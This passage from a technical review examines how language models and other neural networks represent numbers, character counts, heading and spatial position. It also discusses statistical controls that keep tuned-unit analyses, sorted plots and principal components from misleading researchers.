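This is a compressive power law, not a logarithm. The exponent that Cacioli fitted to the models' distances was about 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic. The difference is clear if we compare the distance from 100 to 1,000 with the distance from 1 to 10:

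| Spacing | Distance from 100 to 1,000, relative to 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Exact logarithm | 1 |
| Fitted exponent, 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Exponent predicted from the web pages, 0.23 | 2.9 |
| Even spacing | 100 |

Cacioli argues that any frequency exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression. That range is too wide, because an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, on which the ratio in the table would be 10. The theory correctly predicts strong compression, but the models compress large numbers more than the measured frequencies imply.

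The web pages may differ from the models' actual training data. The distance measure could also exaggerate the compression, since straight-line distances level off along a strongly curved path. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto a line, and the compression they measured depended on how they chose the line. In Llama 2 7B, the line along which the activations varied most gave slightly more compression than a logarithm, while a line chosen to match the numbers' actual values gave roughly a power law with an exponent of 0.4. Results also varied considerably between models.

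A better test would change how often numbers occur in the training text and then measure the spacing, which Cacioli acknowledges not having done. The closest experiment is by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, who trained language models with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text. They examined the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens at its input, and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from them. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

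| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

The last version preserves how often each number occurs but removes every link between numbers and their surroundings. Frequency alone therefore did not produce a readable code for the last digit. But Fu and colleagues did not measure the spacing of magnitudes or change how steeply frequency falls, so the efficient-coding explanation of logarithmic spacing remains untested in language models.

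### Lines, digits and waves

Researchers have proposed several other accounts of how language models represent numbers. Fangwei Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered values with linear probes and concluded that the code is linear. Amit Levy and Mor Geva (2025) found a separate circular code for each digit. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as a set of sine waves. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found a helix, which *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes as combining linear and periodic parts.

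Much of this can be true at once. Suppose the vector for n contains one coordinate a·g(n), which rises steadily with n, and a pair of coordinates b_k cos(2πn/T_k) and b_k sin(2πn/T_k) for each of several periods T_k. The squared distance between two numbers m and n is then

a²[g(m) − g(n)]² + Σ 2b_k²[1 − cos(2π(m − n)/T_k)]

If g is logarithmic and a is large, distances between widely separated numbers will look logarithmic. A linear probe can still estimate values well, especially over a narrow range where a logarithm is nearly linear. The wave with period 10 gives the last digit. Logarithmic distances, successful linear probes, digit codes and waves can therefore all occur in the same representation.

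If distances between numbers are logarithmic, the numbers cannot also lie at even intervals along a single line. A code made only of separate digits, with no overall magnitude, is hard to reconcile with Cacioli's finding that log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances. However, that analysis controlled for how many digits each number has, but not for which digits.

Cacioli's data cannot rule out waves either. Of the 26 numbers tested, 16 are multiples of ten, and a wave with a period of 2, 5 or 10 has the same value at all 16. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the simpler models fitted badly, and they never did.

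Štefánik and colleagues tested waves directly with a probe built from sine waves. The probe recovered the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text, including numbers left out of its training. Across the layers of six models, its accuracy was above 90% in most cases. This precision suggests that Llama's ratio-dependent errors come from converting phrases like "three dozen" or from making the comparison, not from representing large numbers imprecisely. Llama was also 99.9% correct when comparing plain numerals.

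However, a periodic pattern can exist without being useful. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than their transformer, but a linear classifier could not recover the last digit from it.

A simple code shows how this happens. Let m be the number of complete tens in n and r the last digit, and represent n by the single value r + 3m. The value drops after every tenth number, so the code has a strong component with period 10. But 6, 13 and 20 all have the value 6, so no decoder can recover the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear readout of the remainder requires some power at the corresponding period, but that no amount of power is sufficient.

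### Why character-count ranges widen

The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond over wider ranges as the count grows. The dictionary alone probably does not cause this, because the response ranges of the classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained for individual counts also widen.

Frequency could explain it. Every line that reaches character 100 has already passed character 20, so high counts must be rarer than low ones, and efficient coding would assign them fewer features. The exact prediction depends on the line widths in the training text. If most lines were about 80 characters wide, for example, all counts up to about 80 would be almost equally common, so the features should be evenly spaced up to that point and much sparser beyond it.

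The other explanation is counting error. The model builds its count from the lengths of tokens, so mistakes can add up. If each token contributes an independent error of about one character and tokens average four characters, the typical error after s characters is

√(s/4)

This is about 2.2 characters at a count of 20 and 4.5 at a count of 80. The useful width of a feature would then double when the count quadruples. Spreading high counts further apart in activation space would not help, because it would spread the errors by the same factor.

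The observed widening is consistent with both explanations. Comparing lines that reach the same count through a few long tokens or many short ones could separate them, because this changes the accumulated error but not how common the count is. Retraining a small model on text with different line widths would instead change how common each count is while leaving the accumulated error the same. Nobody appears to have done either experiment.

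### Recurrent networks that learn to track heading

Ring-attractor theory is easier to test in recurrent networks. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network of 100 units, with initially random connections, to track a heading. The network received the starting direction and then only the speed and direction of each turn, and it had to output the sine and cosine of the current heading.

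After training, 88 units were active, and they fell into two classes. Compass units responded mainly to heading, while shifters responded to both heading and turns in one direction. The preferred headings in each class covered the whole circle. Compass units with similar preferences excited each other, and those with opposite preferences inhibited each other. Shifters excited compass units whose preferred headings were slightly further round than their own in the direction of the turn. This is close to the arrangement that theorists had designed by hand and anatomists found in flies, although a shifter in the trained network connects to more compass units than its counterpart in the fly.

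With no turning input, the network held its heading despite noise, and its activity settled into a ring, with two dimensions capturing 91% of the variance. The ring alone is weak evidence of a ring attractor, because the sine and cosine that the network had to report already trace a circle. The interventions on its connections are more convincing. When Cueva and colleagues cut the compass units' outgoing connections, the bump disappeared, and when they restored the connections, a bump formed again without any external input. Cutting the connections from the clockwise shifters made the bump drift anticlockwise, while disconnecting both sets of shifters left it in place.

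Cueva and colleagues also varied the speed of the turns during training. Slow turns produced more compass units, and fast turns produced more shifters. The network thus adapted to the statistics of its input, as efficient coding would suggest, but it did so by changing the number of units of each type rather than the spacing of their preferred headings.

### Circles without attractors in transformers

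A ring attractor applies the same connections over and over. If each step halves any disturbance away from the ring, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. A single pass through a standard transformer works differently:

x₁ = F₀(x₀), x₂ = F₁(x₁), x₃ = F₂(x₂), …

Each layer applies its own function F only once per pass, so the activity has no time to settle and no stable state to return to. A circle of weekdays can still appear in layer after layer, because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, which carries most of that activation forward.

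The circle shows only that the network represents neighbouring days with similar vectors. Unconnected cells driven by tuned input can also produce a circle, so the circle is not evidence of an attractor.

Text generation creates a loop, since each new token joins the next input and later tokens can use stored activations from earlier ones. A model could in principle use this loop to hold a value steady. To test for this, researchers could shift the value at one token, also push the activation off its usual curve, and check whether activations at later tokens keep the new value but return to the curve. The character count would be a poor candidate for this test because the model recomputes it at every token.

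### Band cells, grid cells and position codes

A transformer might benefit from the geometry of a spatial code even without an attractor. In *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) first compared two kinds of circuit for tracking position on a floor. Band cells fire in parallel stripes, so a ring attractor can track position along one direction, and two rings cover the floor. Grid cells need a two-dimensional sheet, which takes m² cells with m cells per dimension, compared with 2m for the two rings.

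In the simulations, each circuit had five modules with different spacings, along with extra rings or sheets to move the activity. With 225 cells in total, each ring had seven or eight cells, while each sheet was only a three-by-three square. With 225 or 400 cells, the grid circuit's errors were roughly ten times as large as the band circuit's. The grid circuit needed 900 cells to approach the accuracy the band circuit achieved with 225.

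Some of this gap may come from imprecise tuning. Chu and colleagues used the same basic connection strength at every size, while Noorman and colleagues had shown that a torus of 16 cells can hold a position almost perfectly if the strength is right. The simulations by Chu and colleagues also had no noise inside the circuits. They show only that grid circuits need many cells under one set of conditions.

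Grid cells do better at representing distance. Chu and colleagues trained small networks so that distances between responses matched distances between nearby places. The units tended to develop hexagonal patterns like those of grid cells when the target was straight-line distance, and stripes when it was distance along the two axes, as on a grid of city streets.

Vision transformers face a related problem. They divide an image into patches and need a code for each patch's position. A common method, rotary encoding, rotates parts of a patch's vectors by angles proportional to its position, so that attention depends on the displacement between patches. The standard version treats the two axes separately, which makes the positional part of the attention score

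F(Δx) + G(Δy)

As a result, patches at the same distance can score differently depending on direction. Chu and colleagues instead used three directions 120° apart and rotated them by a different amount in each attention head. Averaged over distances of 1 to 16 patches, the variation between directions fell from 4.7% of the mean score to 0.6%. They also made a version with two directions per head and trained a position code to preserve straight-line distances.

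The effect on accuracy was less clear (all figures are percentages):

| Position code | Everyday objects | Fingerprints | Palm prints | Satellite images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, standard | 57.0 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 94.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned, grid-inspired | 58.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 94.1 | 72.7 |
| Rotary, standard | 64.8 | 96.2 | 78.0 | 91.4 | 74.0 |
| Rotary, grid-inspired, two directions | 64.4 | 95.4 | 81.7 | 91.5 | 75.0 |
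| Rotary, grid-inspired, three directions | 65.1 | 96.6 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 73.5 |

None of the three grid-inspired codes beats its standard counterpart on all five tasks, although Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The rotary codes differ by at most one percentage point on every task except palm prints. The figures in the table come from a single random seed. When Chu and colleagues repeated the satellite task with three seeds, the learned grid-inspired code had the highest average accuracy, though it had narrowly trailed the standard learned code in the table.

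## Controls: when tuned units mislead

A family of smooth, overlapping tuning curves can appear in a network with random weights, and a researcher's choice of training target or plotting method can also produce one. The curves alone therefore don't show that the network has a mechanism for representing a variable.

### Number units in a network trained on objects

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019), Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder trained a network to name the main object in photographs. They then showed it 336 images containing between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes, with seven images for each of 16 numbers in each of three sets. One set varied the dots' size and spacing at random, another kept their total area and density constant, and the third varied the items' shapes but kept their overall outline the same.

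A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of items (p < 0.01) but not on the image set or on the combination of the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Their tuning curves looked much like those of number cells in monkeys. The curves widened as the preferred number increased, fitted a compressed number scale better than a linear one, and most often peaked at small numbers.

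Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge, from these units alone, whether two images had the same number of items. The network was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its usual level.

### How random weights produce number tuning

Units can meet the criterion without any training on objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) reports that 12.8% of units met it when the same network was given random weights. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports 9.58% after shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, another image classifier. These units' tuning curves also widened with number, and a classifier could use their responses to compare the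 number of items in two images. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), a summary of the group's full paper, adds that the comparison worked even when the number of items conflicted with cues such as their total area.

Jang and colleagues explain the tuning by units in earlier layers whose responses steadily rise or fall with number. A later unit adds these up with random weights, and the sum can peak in between. In this made-up example, the later unit also subtracts a threshold and outputs zero if the result is negative:

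| Number of items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Falling unit | 4 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Rising + falling − 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rising + 3 × falling − 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the later unit responds most strongly to 4. Tripling the falling unit's weight moves the peak to 2. Random weights of different sizes therefore give a family of units with different preferred numbers. The peak appears because the rising curve levels off at high numbers and the falling curve is flat at low ones. If both were straight lines, their sum would be too. In the shuffled AlexNet, units that preferred small numbers received strong input from falling units, as this account predicts.

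Nasr and colleagues' trained network may work differently. In the two preceding layers, only 0.9% and 2.3% of the units had responses that rose or fell steadily with number, and removing the responses of all these units hardly changed the tuned units.

Untrained networks can contain units selective for faces as well as number, as Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. Such results show that tuned units are poor evidence that a network learned to represent a variable. The tuning may still be useful, and the KAIST researchers see number tuning as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals.

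### Whether the number units matter

Zhang and Wu argue that the number units are a statistical mistake caused by using too few images. With 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of number-selective units in the object-trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the original result. If every unit responded at random, about 1% would pass the test, or some 370 units, but 3,601 passed. The criterion probably explains much of the decline, because it requires the image set to have no significant effect, and small effects become significant as the sample grows.

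Suppose a unit's average responses to two image sets differ by 0.2 standard deviations. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images and the difference is 1.5 standard errors, too small to detect at p < 0.01. With 80 per combination, the difference is 5.1 standard errors, so the unit fails the test although its behaviour has not changed. The larger sample shows that the units respond to other visual properties as well as number.

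Units can meet this criterion. When Zhang and Wu trained the same network to classify images by the number of items, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But when the items' sizes varied 50% more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%, and most of the errors were on images with more than four items. Even units that pass a strict test may therefore be tuned to number only for familiar kinds of images.

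Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, replaced the dots with computer-generated images of everyday objects and tested three networks on 16,000 images. The network trained only on objects had the highest share of number-selective units, 0.39%, but classified number poorly. In the network trained only on number, just 0.05% of units were number-selective, and all of them preferred 28 or 30. This network still classified number well and could partly generalise to new objects, so its number code must be spread across units that fail the selectivity test.

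Two other experiments suggest that the selective units are not essential. According to Brandes and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) reports that decoding number from units selected with dot images was no better than chance on realistic images, and that leaving these units out improved decoding from the rest of the network. Truong, Noei and Karami (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and concluded that number detectors were not critical to the population's representation of number.

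However, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that removing the units tuned to zero impaired the network's judgements of zero. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* found that AlexNet's population code for number in more realistic images depended on training, although that training did not involve number. D'Amato and colleagues trained networks only to reconstruct images, yet they could read the number of squares in an image, up to 50, from their highest-capacity network with an average error of 1.7. Networks can evidently learn about number without being taught it, but counting tuned units is a poor way to find out whether they have.

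### Grid cells and the choice of training target

Several groups have trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its velocity, a task called path integration. Some of the networks' units fired in a regular triangular pattern like that of grid cells, which suggested that the task itself produces the pattern.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained networks with many different settings. Almost all the networks learned the task, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose a particular kind of training target.

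The target matters because these networks often learn to output the activity of simulated place cells rather than a pair of coordinates, and the researcher chooses those cells' tuning curves. Grid-like units appeared when every place cell had a single field of similar size, shaped like a narrow Gaussian minus a broader one.

We can see why by breaking the place cells' shared tuning curve into waves. The size of the wave with frequency k, in radians per centimetre, is

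Gaussian: F(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2)

Difference of Gaussians: F(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

The Gaussian's largest component is at k = 0, so it favours no particular wavelength. The difference is zero at k = 0 and largest at

k² = 4 ln(σ₂/σ₁)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)

If the two widths are 12 cm and 17 cm, the strongest waves are about 64 cm long. Three of these waves at 60° to one another add up to a triangular pattern with peaks about 74 cm apart. The researcher's choice of widths determines this spacing, and the calculation doesn't involve path integration.

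Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, use the theory of pattern formation to explain when grids appear in trained networks and why requiring firing rates to be nonnegative favours a hexagonal arrangement. They also report that these networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do. In a reply to the 2022 critique, Sorscher and colleagues argued that grid cells appear in just those conditions where their theory predicts them, and that the failures are therefore not evidence against it.

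The critics were not persuaded. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) restated the argument that researchers insert the grids through mechanisms unrelated to the task. According to the 2022 critique, the networks' grid units also lack key properties of biological grid cells.

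Both sides accept that the target affects whether grids appear, so much of this dispute is about interpretation. The theory could explain grid cells if place cells in the brain had the required tuning. But a researcher who finds grid-like units in one trained network cannot attribute them to path integration without also training networks on the same task with other targets. The hexagons and stripes in Chu and colleagues' networks also depended on the target.

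### A tidy diagonal from random numbers

Researchers often display a tuned population as a grid of colours, with one row per unit and one column per value. They sort the rows by preferred value so that the peaks form a diagonal. This sorting produces a diagonal even when the units respond at random.

Suppose each of 100 units has an average response to each of 20 values, and all 2,000 averages are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Every unit still has a largest response, and about five units peak at each value. If we sort the units by where they peak and plot their responses, a bright diagonal appears. The responses along it average 1.87, the expected maximum of 20 such draws, while the rest average −0.10.

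Real tuning curves usually fall off gradually on either side of the peak, but smoothing can also produce this shape. If we replace each response with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the responses next to the peak rise to roughly half the peak's height, so the random units appear to have a tuning width.

The remedy is to sort the units using half of the data and plot the other half in the same order. The diagonal disappears if the responses are random, because a unit's peak in one half does not predict its responses in the other. If the tuning is real, the diagonal remains, and its height in the second half estimates the strength of the tuning without the inflation caused by selection.

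The two halves have to be independent. For dictionary features, this means splitting the data by document. If tokens from one document end up in both halves, a peculiarity of that document can look like tuning that replicates.

Selection is a concern for large dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues picked ten character-count features out of 10 million. If chance produced a convincing curve once in a million features, a dictionary of that size would contain about ten such curves by chance alone. The count features are not in serious doubt, because averaging over many tokens makes chance curves much rarer and the features have also passed tests on the model's behaviour. A family supported only by a sorted plot would be open to serious doubt.

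### Waves, horseshoes and helices

Principal component analysis has a similar problem. Maxwell Shinn (2023) showed that it can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation, provided the data are smooth.

For a circular variable, this follows from the same mathematics as the ripples in the character-count curve. If the covariance between the responses to two values depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are sines and cosines, whatever causes the smoothness.

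A variable with two ends gives much the same result. Suppose each of many units takes an independent random step up or down from one value to the next. After subtracting each unit's average, the nth component is very nearly

cos(nπx)

where x runs from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the highest. Its share of the variance is about 6/(π²n²), or 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

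Plotting the first two components against each other gives a horseshoe, because

cos 2πx = 2 cos² πx − 1

so the second is just a parabola in terms of the first. Two neighbouring components with higher frequencies trace loops, since one wave gradually falls behind the other. If we add the first component as a third axis, the loops stretch out into something like a helix.

These random units would also look low-dimensional, because their first six components capture about 91% of the variance, compared with 95% for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That curve's low dimensionality, like its ripples, is therefore weak evidence of how the model counts. Random data with the same smoothness is a useful baseline for other curves.

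### Matching readouts from differently organised units

Two networks can also represent the same information with units organised differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Both kinds classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly.

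To compare the networks, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which takes the distances between a network's responses to every pair of images and checks whether another network has the same pattern of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related method. Neither depends on which unit does what. Bertram and colleagues therefore added a measure that treats each unit as a point, with its responses to the images as coordinates, and compares the shapes of the resulting clouds of units. The similarities in the table are to normally trained networks:

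| Measure | Normal training | Extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of the units' organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 32% | 28% |

RSA and CKA did not detect the change, even though units in the networks with the extra objective were more sharply tuned to single digits, and units with the same preferred digit were more strongly connected to each other. This is an experimental example of Kriegeskorte and Wei's point that different tuning curves can produce the same geometry.

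The experiment shows that such a mismatch can occur, but not how often, because the extra objective was designed to create it. The effect on blurred digits was also fairly small. But in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the standard similarity scores close to their maximum, so a high score may reveal little about the other 95%.

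Two dictionaries can likewise allow equally accurate decoding even if one shatters a variable and the other captures it compactly.

### Controls for a feature family

The character count illustrates the controls that a claim about a feature family should pass. The first is testing on held-out data, because every later comparison depends on having a real family to test. Researchers should choose the features and estimate their preferred counts from one set of documents, then measure the tuning curves on another.

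Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure, including training the dictionary, on an untrained network. A transformer with random weights still receives information about the order of its tokens, so some of its features may well be tuned to position. Finding a few tuned features in the trained network is therefore not enough. Their tuning should be more accurate or more useful than the tuning in the untrained network.

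To estimate how many features the selection procedure would find by chance, researchers should repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. Assigning a random count to every token is too lenient a test, because real counts rise steadily along a line and random ones do not. A better control gives each line the counts from a line in another document, starting from a random position, which keeps the steady rise but breaks the link to the text.

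A correlated variable is harder to rule out. The number of tokens since the last line break rises with the number of characters, so a feature tuned to one will appear tuned to the other. Lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens can separate the two. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, took this approach to visual number, using images that let them measure the separate influence of properties such as density and area.

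Only an intervention can show that the network uses the family of features. Deleting the features can miss this, because other units may hold the same information. Replacing one value with another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count, tests a more specific prediction. Random changes of the same size should not have the same effect.
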